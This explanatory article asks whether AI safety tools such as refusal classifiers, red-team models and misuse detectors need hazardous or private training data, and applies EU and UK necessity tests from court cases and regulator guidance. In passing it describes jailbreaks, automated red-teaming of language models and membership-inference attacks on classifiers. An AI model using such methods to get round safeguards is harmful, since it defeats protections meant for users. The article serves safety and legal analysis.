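# Does AI safety research need hazardous or sensitive training data? The question under legal necessity tests

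## What data does AI safety work use, and why is the need for it disputed?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through faults in the systems themselves. Some of it is theory, and much of the rest involves building tools that companies run around large language models. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. The question of dangerous or private data arises most sharply for three of these tools. A refusal classifier blocks harmful requests and answers. A red-team model produces test inputs that reveal another model's failures. A misuse detector looks for signs of harmful activity in how people use a service, often after the activity has taken place.

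All three depend on machine learning. No one could write out every sentence that a refusal classifier should block, so a developer collects many labelled examples, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's labels match those in the examples. Examples of harm are often dangerous to hold, and examples of actual chatbot use come from real people. Developers often say they cannot do without such material. Where people's rights are at stake, courts and regulators accept that claim only if no less intrusive means would work as well.

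### What the tools do and what they learn from

A refusal classifier scores a request or an answer for harmfulness, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a set threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears. At every word or piece of a word, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so that the system can stop it partway through.

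The training examples for both came from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to block and what to allow. Under the rules on chemical weapons, for example, purifying restricted chemicals was blocked and explaining high-school chemistry was allowed. A language model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these, and combined them with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, since a classifier whose only chemistry examples were about weapons might learn to block all chemistry. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a later classifier built on the same idea, uses its written rules to generate harmless requests that share the topic and vocabulary of the harmful ones but differ in intent, such as those a journalist or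 a victim might make.

Such classifiers can also clean a training set. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used one to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the text a language model first learns from, then trained new models on what remained.

Red-team models are named after security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) set out the basic method, in which one model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The developer supplies an instruction about the kind of failure to look for and gets back a set of questions that made the target fail. An earlier project had used about 50,000 human-written examples to train a model to write test cases, but the 2022 method needed none because it steered a general-purpose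 model with short written prompts. A developer can also train the attacking model by rewarding it according to a harmful-content classifier's score, so that it learns from the score rather than from a collection of dangerous text. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attackers trained this way tend to find a few tricks that work and repeat them. The classifier still has to learn from some data, however, and the attacks themselves can become training data, as they did for Sharma and colleagues' classifiers.

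A misuse detector analyses records of conversations and account activity and issues warnings, usually to a human investigator. It draws on past cases of misuse and a large amount of ordinary behaviour. Some abuse looks innocent one message at a time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives automated influence operations as an example, and describes a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. The company also compares unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical patterns of use. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators study real cases, ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the classifiers. Of the three tools, this one relies most directly on real people's data, because detecting unusual activity requires knowing how people normally use the service.

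### Hazardous data, sensitive data and the overlap

This material raises two different concerns. Hazardous data could help someone cause serious harm, or is itself harmful or illegal to hold. Examples include instructions for purifying a restricted chemical, working malicious code, and laboratory measurements of which mutations make a virus spread more easily. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five tiers according to what an AI model could learn from it. The vast majority of biological data falls in the lowest tier, which has no restrictions. The highest tier covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the known wild types.

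Sensitive data is personal data whose use may harm or expose the person it concerns, such as a patient's record or a chat in which someone discusses their sexuality. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists the types that need the most protection, known as special category data, which include data on health, sex life, religion and political opinion. A list of a political party's members, for example, could lead to the people on it losing their jobs, even though it would not help anyone build a weapon.

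Some material is both hazardous and sensitive. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for example, is illegal to hold and also records a crime against an identifiable child. AI-generated images can also be both. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such images, found a web page linking to image generators adapted to reproduce the likeness of 128 named victims.

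Conversations about suicide are a less obvious case of sensitive or hazardous data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Each conversation reveals something about a person's mental health, and if it describes a method, it could also endanger someone who reads it.

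Developers can avoid using the original material in several ways, which address different concerns. Synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model or a program, can keep real people out of the data. It does not necessarily remove the hazard, since an accurate recipe for a poison is equally dangerous whether a model or a chemist wrote it. In the UK, an AI-made abuse image is also illegal to possess. Proxy data is safer material that shares the features a detector must learn. For example, questions about growing a harmless microbe might stand in for questions about growing a pathogen. Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers with codes, so that only someone with separately kept information can identify the people in the data. It helps protect patients in medical records but does not make hazardous information less dangerous.

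Every substitute risks distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. An invented message from a suicidal user may be explicit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that real signals can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation. A detector trained only on explicit messages may miss these signals.

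Such a miss is a false negative: something harmful passes as harmless. A false positive is an alarm over something harmless, such as a toxicology student's homework question. When harm is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. Suppose a detector caught nine in ten of these and wrongly flagged only 1% of all other messages. It would find 450 real cases and raise 9,995 false alarms, so more than 95% of its warnings would be wrong. To reduce that share, a developer has to know how the detector behaves on large amounts of ordinary conversation. Part of the demand for users' data therefore comes from wanting to avoid flagging innocent people, and has little to do with dangerous content.

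### Four stages, four different needs

A project uses data to train a model, tune it (for instance, by choosing the blocking threshold), test the finished tool, and then run it on whatever users send. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinctions. In the European Commission's *Article 3* text, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation before release, and input data are what the system processes in use.

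A developer who needs real or dangerous material at one stage may not need it at another. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on harmful examples written by a model and a pool of harmless ones supplied by outside contractors, without using conversations from Claude's users. To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to try to make it answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. They graded the answers against the detail that an unrestricted model would give, so the test required hazardous text. They also ran improved classifiers on real traffic to measure how often legitimate users would be refused, and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. Other data might also have worked for that measurement, but a developer's claim to need users' data can be false for training a tool and still arguable for testing it.

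Tuning raises a similar problem, because a threshold that looks right on invented requests may block too much or too little of real ones. But real data can be insufficient when the relevant conversations are rare. For this reason, OpenAI supplements its measurements of real ChatGPT use with tests on difficult scenarios chosen to provoke failures.

Once deployed, the tool has to read what users write, so the argument shifts to how much it reads and what it keeps. OpenAI's 2026 update introduced short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations. The company says it scopes them narrowly, keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

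### Which rules apply

The GDPR's necessity tests apply to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Human-rights courts apply a similar test when a measure interferes with a right such as privacy. Files of nerve agent recipes that name no one are not personal data, so a data protection regulator would have no ground to ask whether a company needed them. Other rules govern whether the company may keep them, and not all of those rules include a necessity test.

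Criminal law tends to focus on who holds the material and why. In the UK, the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which includes academic research. The defence depends on the purpose of the possession, not on whether the researcher could have used milder material. Universities add their own conditions. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* guidance very strongly advises getting approval from an ethics committee before opening or storing such documents, and the university provides secure storage for them.

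The law on abuse imagery is much stricter. The 2026 Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an AI model adapted to generate CSAM, but lets a minister permit chosen organisations to hold one for purposes such as testing. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) announced that this testing defence would also cover work on extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

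Research policy has come closer to a necessity test. A 2017 US rule allowed funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous only if there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at lower risk. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objected that the condition excluded almost nothing, because a different method hardly ever answers exactly the same question. Evans wanted reviewers to consider safer experiments that serve the same goal, such as a vaccine or better disease surveillance. One analysis had found the risky experiments uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research. Defenders of the experiments argued that nothing else could show conclusively that a virus can become able to cause a pandemic.

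An AI developer can likewise define its purpose so that it needs hazardous data. Testing how well a classifier learns from real weapons documents requires those documents, but other material might be enough if the aim is to block requests for weapons.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced those rules. It bars federal money for the most dangerous experiments and sends possible cases to an independent body that reviews risks and benefits, but it sets no express test of alternatives. It prohibits purely computational work only if a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part.

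Anthropic gives some users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, after manually checking the organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. Bloomfield and colleagues propose borrowing from privacy law. Secure research environments would by default hold only the variables that a stated aim requires, and would use derived features instead of raw genetic sequences where feasible. The GDPR has a similar rule for personal data, called data minimisation.

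### The dispute

Those who ask for the data argue that a detector cannot recognise what was missing from its training data. Results from two biological models support this only indirectly, because the models predict and design biological material rather than detect misuse. When developers left viral proteins out of the training data of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes trained without viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, was poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses, and it improved at related tasks once researchers gave it some of the missing sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these results as a reason to restrict such data, since what a model learns from it could also help an attacker.

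Those who doubt the need argue that safety models can usually be trained without real hazardous or sensitive data. A classifier can learn from written rules and invented examples, and a red-team model can learn from another model's scores. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which covers detecting psychological risk in chatbot conversations, argues that synthetic conversations and datasets from outside the service can replace routine human review of users' chats, both for training a detector and for checking it.

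## What do courts mean by "necessary"?

European courts call a measure necessary if nothing less intrusive would work as well, whereas in everyday speech the word means that one cannot do without something. Most of the leading cases arose from ordinary disputes, such as those over a scraped trolleybus or a camera in a lift, and very few involve AI. But the same test applies to a developer who wants users' conversations for a misuse detector as to the residents who wanted the camera.

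### From the EU Charter to the GDPR

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Neither protection is absolute. Under Article 52(1), a limit on a right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be proportionate, and it must be necessary for a public interest or for protecting other people's rights. Courts usually work through this in four questions:

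1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive achieve the aim as well?
4. Does the benefit justify the intrusion that remains?

Suppose a company wants to train a misuse detector on its users' conversations. Preventing misuse of its own service would count as a legitimate aim. The training would be suitable if the detector learned anything useful from the conversations, which is a low bar. Using the conversations would be unnecessary if invented ones produced an equally good detector. If not, a court would still weigh the better detector against the users' loss of privacy, and the company could lose.

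The Charter is addressed to public bodies, and its necessity test applies to companies mainly through data protection law. Article 6(1) GDPR gives six grounds for processing personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using it. One is consent. The other five require the processing to be "necessary" for a contract, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task or a legitimate interest. An AI company that has not asked for consent will usually rely on legitimate interest.

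The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what these words mean. National courts send it questions about EU law and apply its answers to the facts, so its judgments often leave something for the national court to check. In *Rigas satiksme* (2017), the CJEU split the legitimate interest ground into three conditions, all of which the processing must meet. Someone must have a legitimate interest, they must need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The case fell under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the test has stayed the same. None of the conditions covers suitability separately, so courts deal with it as part of necessity.

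Data minimisation also limits how much personal data can be used. Article 5(1)(c) GDPR requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A company might need some customer records and still break this rule by using all of them. The CJEU tells national courts to examine necessity and data minimisation together.

The CJEU's fullest wording of the necessity test comes from *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in 2023. The court told the German court to check that Meta's interests "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that restrict people's rights less. A use of data therefore fails the test if some alternative is both at least as effective and less intrusive. A classifier trained on invented messages does not make real ones unnecessary if it misses much more harm. Nor does an equally good classifier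 trained on another group's private messages, because it is no less intrusive. The word "reasonably" also suggests that an alternative has to be realistic.

### Less data for the same purpose

Often the alternative is to use data that reveal less. In the CJEU's *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), an Austrian living in Germany wanted the authorities to delete his entry in a central register of foreign nationals. Germany kept no such register of its own citizens. It used the foreigners' register to apply residence law, compile statistics and fight crime, and the court assessed each use separately.

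For residence law, the alternative to a central register was about 7,700 district registers, which already listed every inhabitant. The judges held that a central register could be necessary if it helped officials apply the law more effectively, even if the district registers held all the relevant data. It could contain only the data needed for that task, and only the authorities responsible for the task could have access. The judges also held that keeping named records for statistics could never be necessary, because counting migrants requires only anonymous information. Using the register to fight crime failed because it discriminated against foreigners, so the judges did not need to consider alternatives.

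A record could be necessary for one purpose but not for another. For example, an AI company that wants to know how many of its users ask about weapons may not need to know who they are.

*Rīgas satiksme* began in December 2012, when a taxi passenger in Riga opened a door into a passing trolleybus. The trolleybus company wanted to sue, and asked the police for the passenger's name, identity number and address. The police gave only the name. The CJEU found that a name did not identify the passenger precisely enough for a lawsuit, so the company also needed the address, the identity number or both. Latvia's data protection agency had suggested that the company could instead ask the civil registry or apply to a court for the evidence. The Latvian court doubted that either would work without the missing details, and the CJEU did not rule on this. The CJEU concluded that EU law allowed the police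 to disclose the data but did not require them to.

The French rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket online, and an association called Mousse objected. In *Mousse* (C-394/23), decided in January 2025, the CJEU said the title did not appear indispensable to a contract for a train journey, since the company could address everyone with a gender-neutral polite formula. SNCF Connect also had night trains with carriages reserved for one gender, but the court did not accept this as a reason to ask every customer, including those travelling by day.

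A Dresden court applied similar reasoning to a single photograph. Someone had reported a badly parked car by uploading a picture that also showed a passenger. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), the court held that the report did not require the passenger's image and awarded the passenger €100. The picture could have served its purpose with the passenger's face blurred or cropped out.

### The same tool with tighter limits

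An alternative can also be a more limited version of the same measure. In the CJEU's *Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019), a Romanian flat owner objected to three cameras in the common parts of the building. Vandals had repeatedly damaged the lift, and thieves had broken into several flats. The residents' association had already tried an intercom and a magnetic card system at the entrance, but the crimes continued.

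That failed attempt was good evidence that a card system would not be enough, and the judges counted it in the association's favour. They still wanted the association to examine whether the cameras could run only at night or outside working hours, and to block or blur images of areas that did not need surveillance. *The CJEU is Always Watching*, by English barristers at Panopticon, reads this as a duty to consider such limits, which is weaker than a duty to adopt them.

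The association's interest also had to be real, not hypothetical, at the time of filming, but the judges did not require that a crime had already happened. This matters for AI safety because a developer may want to prevent a kind of misuse that no one has yet attempted on its service. It would need to show a present risk, but would not have to wait until someone had been harmed.

After a server fault in 2018, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It kept the copy for around eighteen months after fixing the fault, until an ethical hacker got into it. In *Digi* (C-77/21), decided in 2022, the CJEU held that a company may reuse customer data for testing and correcting errors if this purpose is compatible with the original one. The two purposes were connected in this case, since errors could damage the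 service that customers had paid for. But Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections required.

*Digi* gives AI developers some support for testing on real data. It does not settle whether the company should have used synthetic customer records instead, because the Hungarian court asked only about the change of purpose and the storage time.

*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) concerned a much larger collection of data. National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024) explains that the Austrian Supreme Court asked whether the GDPR limited Meta's use of data from outside Facebook for advertising. The CJEU held that data minimisation barred Meta from combining everything it obtained about a person, on or off its platform, and analysing it for targeted advertising without any time limit or any distinction between types of data.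 A safety team that wants to keep every conversation indefinitely in case it later proves useful would face a similar objection, even though its purpose is more sympathetic.

### Which purposes count

The German competition case against Meta tested necessity for several purposes at once. Meta collected data about Facebook users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked that data to the users' accounts. It gave many reasons for doing so, and several resemble those AI companies give for using customers' data.

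The CJEU accepted that keeping the network secure was a legitimate interest. It then told the German court to find out whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to protect Facebook's internal security, and whether something less intrusive would work equally well. So a legitimate aim was not enough, and the particular data in dispute had to be necessary to achieve it.

The judges accepted that a company may have a legitimate interest in improving its product, and that using personal data may be necessary for this. But they doubted that the interest could outweigh users' rights in this case, especially those of children, because the collection was so large, affected users so much and went beyond what they could reasonably expect.

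Two other purposes failed more completely. A private company cannot normally claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to share with the police, because that is unrelated to its commercial activity, though it may process data when the law requires it to. A social network also cannot justify broad, preventive data collection by saying that it might save someone's life, because the ground for protecting vital interests covers more specific situations, such as an epidemic or a natural disaster.

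A misuse detector can serve several of these purposes. Blocking a fraudster's account protects the service, but building a file on the fraudster for the police does not obviously do so. A suicide detector is harder to classify because it is meant to protect life but scans the messages of many people who are in no danger. Its developer would probably do better to argue that a chatbot company has a legitimate interest in keeping its product from harming users. The CJEU did not rule on whether "research and innovation for social good" is a legitimate interest, because the German court had not explained how that interest could justify the processing.

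### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the data. *Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (European Citizenship)* records Advocate General Poiares Maduro's advice to the CJEU that an authority "must demonstrate that the measure is the least restrictive" for its aim. For companies, the CJEU derived a similar burden from Article 5 GDPR. The controller (the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must prove that the processing is lawful.

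Taken literally, this would require a developer to disprove every possible alternative. In practice, the argument is usually about a few alternatives that someone has named. The Romanian residents could point to the card system they had tried. Similarly, a developer can compare a classifier trained on real messages with one trained on invented messages, but only if they have trained both.

Courts do not always consider whether a less restrictive measure was available. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras to catch staff who were stealing. The dissenting judges, whose opinion appears on Lexploria, complained that the Spanish court had called the cameras necessary without considering whether the employer could have used such a measure.

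### The Cologne ruling on AI training

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the necessity test to AI training. Meta had announced on 14 April that it would train its AI model on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, starting on 27 May. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, asked for an urgent injunction on 12 May, and the court refused it on 23 May. The organisation has published the judgment (15 UKl 2/25).

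Meta described its aim as building an assistant adapted to regional customs. The consumer organisation proposed anonymised or synthetic data instead. It also suggested that Meta could train only on people's interactions with its AI, and argued that Meta had to show a need for every data point. Almost no large training set could meet that last requirement, since removing one post from millions makes no measurable difference to the model.

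The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. They found that scraping the open web would not have supplied the regional data Meta wanted and would have intruded more on people's rights, because Meta's protective measures would not have applied. According to the journal Betriebs-Berater (2025), the court also thought that no one could reliably anonymise so much data. Meta removed some identifying details, and the court counted this towards data minimisation. The court refused to set demands that no one could meet, since European regulators had already accepted that a legitimate interest can justify AI training.

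In balancing the interests, the court counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and that users could object. It recognised that a model might memorise personal details and that an account holder's objection would not protect a friend or child who appeared in someone else's post. It also found that users could have expected AI training only for posts made on or after 26 June 2024. Even so, it did not find that users' interests outweighed Meta's.

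The ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but it is weak evidence about whether real data are technically necessary. Meta bore the burden of proof, but because the proceedings were urgent, it only had to show that its case was slightly more likely than not. The court had little time, although the hearing lasted six hours (CR-online, 2025), and no one had trained two models and compared them. Meta's stated aim also helped it, because a model that must learn regional habits needs material from the region. A classifier that must recognise a request for nerve agent would need a different argument. When the court balanced the interests, what helped Meta most was that other people could already read the data, which is not true of users' private conversations with a chatbot.

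Another German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a similar application against Meta in August 2025 because the matter was not urgent, and its decision added little about what counts as necessary.

### How strict is "strictly necessary"?

The CJEU often says that limits on data protection must apply only so far as is "strictly necessary". British judges have preferred "reasonably necessary". In *South Lanarkshire Council v Scottish Information Commissioner* (2013), a man had asked a Scottish council how many of its workers were at particular points on the pay scale, to check whether it paid men and women equally. The council refused, partly to protect its employees' data. Lady Hale, giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in favour of disclosure, held that "necessary" here meant reasonably necessary rather than absolutely or strictly necessary.

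The two approaches differ less than their wording suggests. Lady Hale also agreed with Poiares Maduro's account of the test in *Huber*, and said that a measure is not necessary if something less would achieve the aim. On either approach, a measure fails if a less intrusive alternative would be equally effective. The CJEU also accepts that data can be "strictly necessary" for an ordinary purpose such as bringing a claim. In *Rīgas satiksme*, it used that phrase and still allowed the trolleybus company to have more than a name, because a name alone was not enough to sue.

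Even the CJEU's usage varies. The headline of its press release on Huber, *A centralised register of foreign nationals may contain only those data* (2008), uses "strictly necessary", while the judgment uses just "necessary". "Strictly" probably matters most in doubtful cases, where it encourages a judge to look harder at each category of data and be less willing to take the company's word.

A company that relies on a contract faces a more demanding test. In the German case against Meta, the CJEU held that the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to something the contract promises. Personalised content was useful to Facebook's users, but Meta could offer them a social network without it. An AI company that used its contract with users to justify its detector would have to show that it could not provide the promised chatbot without it. A detector that improves the chatbot's safety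 a little would not pass that test, although it might pass the one for legitimate interest.

### When the safer option works slightly less well

The comparison rule gives a clear answer when the less intrusive option works equally well, but substitutes for real data are often slightly worse. Suppose a detector trained on users' messages catches 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and one trained on invented messages catches 93, with the same number of false alarms. On the CJEU's wording, using the real messages can still count as necessary, because the invented ones are not "just as effective". A court would then weigh the two extra catches against the users' loss of privacy.

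Several rulings fit this reading. The central register in Huber could pass because it might help officials apply the law more effectively than the district registers did, and the judges set no minimum for the improvement. German courts consider an alternative only if it is "equally suitable", so a small advantage can be enough there too.

Courts have applied the necessity test to fraud prevention, the closest parallel in these cases to detecting misuse. In *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered a mobile phone company that had sent a credit agency its customers' identity details and notice that they had opened or closed a contract. Most of these customers had done nothing suspicious. But some fraudsters took out many contracts in a short time to get expensive phones, and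 only shared records would reveal the pattern. The company estimated that it lost a seven-figure sum each year to such fraud and to false identities. According to Loschelder (2025), the judges found no milder means that worked equally well, and they held that preventing fraud could justify the transfers.

The reasoning resembles the argument for training a misuse detector on ordinary conversations. But the phone case involved records such as a name and the date of a contract, which reveal much less about a person than a month of chatbot conversations.

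Three months earlier, OLG München (2025), the Munich appeal court, had looked more closely at the alternatives in a similar case. A lower court had suggested that phone companies could prevent fraud by using more staff, checking customers more strictly or changing what they offered. The appeal judges rejected these alternatives under the necessity test because, although they might be milder, they did not suit a highly automated mass business. This is generous to companies, since a phone company could presumably pay for more manual checks. The judges treated automation as part of the aim, which allowed them to call an alternative unsuitable when it was only expensive. An AI company could make the same argument against human review or paying experts to write realistic test messages.

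Other cases suggest a different standard, that the alternative only has to be good enough. In the Romanian case, the CJEU wanted the association to consider whether filming only at night would be "sufficient". A camera that is off during the day will presumably miss some daytime thieves, so the judges cannot have meant that the restricted system must catch as many people. In *Rīgas satiksme*, they asked whether a name identified the passenger with "sufficient precision". In Huber's case, anonymous data were enough for statistics, and no one asked whether named records might have made them slightly more accurate.

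The kind of aim may explain part of the difference. Some aims can be fully met. Once a company has enough data to sue a passenger, for example, further data add nothing. But a system for preventing fraud or detecting misuse can nearly always catch a little more. For aims of this kind, strictly requiring alternatives to be equally effective lets almost any improvement justify more data. Evans found the same weakness in the US rule on dangerous virus research.

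British law can deal with this within the necessity test. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". On that wording, the detector that catches 93 requests could make the other detector unnecessary, if a court thought the loss acceptable. The objection is that a judge deciding what is acceptable must already compare the loss of safety with the gain in privacy, which is the purpose of the final balancing stage. An advantage of making the comparison at that stage is that the judge must say openly what weighs on each side.

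EU law mostly takes that second route, and a small improvement in safety can easily be outweighed. In the German case against Meta, the judges were willing to accept that personal data might be necessary to improve a product, but doubted that the improvement could justify so much collection. They considered the scale of the collection, its effect on users, what users could reasonably expect and whether any of them were children. In the Romanian case, the CJEU added that using data from non-public sources is a more serious intrusion than using public data. A developer whose detector improves by two points when trained on private conversations may therefore pass the necessity test but fail the balancing test, though the same improvement might have justified using public posts.

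## What must a developer show a data protection regulator?

Most disputes over training data never reach a court. A developer is more likely to have to explain itself to a data protection regulator, which will ask for reasons that the developer wrote down before it used the data. The EU's national regulators coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes guidance on applying the GDPR. In November 2026 the board finalised *Guidelines 1/2024*, which covers legitimate interest as a legal ground for using personal data. *Guidelines 1/2024* tells any company relying on this ground to assess and document its interest, its need for the data and how that interest weighs against people's rights before it starts.

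Many large technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead in supervising them. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which firms discuss planned AI products with the Commission before launch, while it can still influence the design.

### The two necessity questions

The Irish regulator also prompted the EDPB's main guidance on AI, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), by asking how a developer can show that legitimate interest covers building and running a model, and what happens if the training was unlawful.

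Safety teams should have little trouble showing a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, precisely described, and real rather than speculative. The board's examples include developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving threat detection in an information system. A detector for scammers who use a chatbot fits the first example well. According to EDPB (2026), a report on a public consultation, the board has also accepted that legitimate interest may cover an online platform's voluntary searches for illegal content, and businesses and other respondents supported this position.

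The necessity test then has two parts. The company must show that using the data will let it pursue its purpose, and that it has no less intrusive way of doing so. The first part is easy to pass but still worth checking. If nobody has ever asked a company's chatbot for a nerve agent recipe, the company cannot use its stored conversations to train a classifier to recognize such requests. It could still use them to train the classifier not to flag harmless chemistry questions, but that is a different purpose and the company would have to state it.

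On the second part, the EDPB tells regulators to treat personal data as unnecessary if a model that involves none could also achieve the purpose. Anthropic trained a refusal classifier on model-written requests and contractors' data, so a developer that wants to train one on users' chats would have to explain why its own classifier needs them.

The opinion gives two answers on how effective the alternative must be. Its main text uses the CJEU's phrase "just as effectively". A footnote quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro's advice in the Huber case that it is enough for the alternative "to be able to perform adequately", even if the central register is more effective. In the earlier example, real messages raise a detector's catches from 93 to 95 in 100. Using them passes the necessity test under the main text, but fails under the footnote if 93 is adequate. The main text is probably the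 safer guide, because the board repeated its wording in the November 2026 guidelines.

Under the opinion, regulators should also pay particular attention to the amount of personal data involved. For example, a developer would have to explain why it wants ten million conversations if ten thousand might be enough.

Part of the opinion helps developers who want to test on real data. The board accepts that a company may process personal data to avoid bias and errors if it names this purpose clearly and cannot achieve it effectively with synthetic or anonymised data. Checking how often a detector flags innocent users would fit this purpose. The developer would find it harder to prove that invented conversations would give a misleading error rate.

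The less intrusive options available can also depend on whether the company deals directly with the people whose data it wants. A chatbot provider can ask its users for permission, but a company that collects strangers' posts from the web usually cannot. Volunteers could supply many of the harmless examples a scam detector needs, but scammers are unlikely to share their conversations.

### Safeguards and the balance of interests

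Passing the necessity test is often not enough. Most of the companies in an EDPB digest of regulators' decisions failed the balancing test, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

A developer of a safety tool can point to the EDPB's view that using AI to identify harmful content can support people's right to mental integrity, and that regulators may take account of controls against a model's misuse. But the EDPB also warns that blocking content can restrict free expression, and that mass data collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves. A suicide detector could get help for one person but discourage another from talking at all. A company also cannot establish that users expect their data to be used for AI training just by mentioning it in its privacy policy.

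If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add what the board calls mitigating measures. These include replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason.

Not all of these measures suit a misuse detector. Scammers, for example, would want to opt out. A company could perhaps let users keep their conversations out of the training set while still scanning them for misuse, and accept that it would lose some harmful examples. Pseudonymisation can also be a problem if it stops the developer from linking messages from the same account, because some abuse shows up only as a pattern. The board accepts that such a measure may be inappropriate if the developer has shown a reasonable need to gather different data about one person.

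In 2024 the board said that companies should not confuse mitigating measures with steps the GDPR requires anyway. Securing the data properly would therefore not count in a company's favour. By contrast, the November 2026 guidelines let required safeguards count in the balancing test, according to Wery's *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (2026), a lawyer's commentary. Wery also reads them as discouraging regulators from substituting their own judgement for a company's when the company has acted reasonably. If so, a careful written assessment has become more valuable, since it is the obvious way for a company to show that it acted reasonably.

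### If the training was unlawful

A developer that uses personal data unlawfully could lose its model. Regulators can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing part of the dataset is impossible, the EDPB says regulators may order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, where that is proportionate. They may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

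Deleting a misuse detector might leave people exposed to fraud while the company built another. The board's suggested factors for choosing a penalty include the gravity of the breach, the risk to the people whose data the company used, and technical and financial feasibility. They do not expressly include the risk to the people the tool protects, but the list is not exhaustive, so a developer could raise that risk.

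Unlawful training may also cause problems for companies that later acquire the classifier. A firm that buys one containing personal data should check where those data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. A classifier counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. If it is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later operation, though the GDPR would still cover the new messages it reads.

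A refusal classifier that returns only a score cannot reproduce someone's conversation, but that does not make it anonymous. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes attacks that use a model's confidence to work out whether a particular person was in its training data. These attacks work because a model's confidence tends to be unusually high for people whose data was used to train it. The ICO's examples of groups for whom this would be a serious risk include patients with dementia or HIV. The risk would be similar for people who have talked to a chatbot about suicide.

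### French and British guidance

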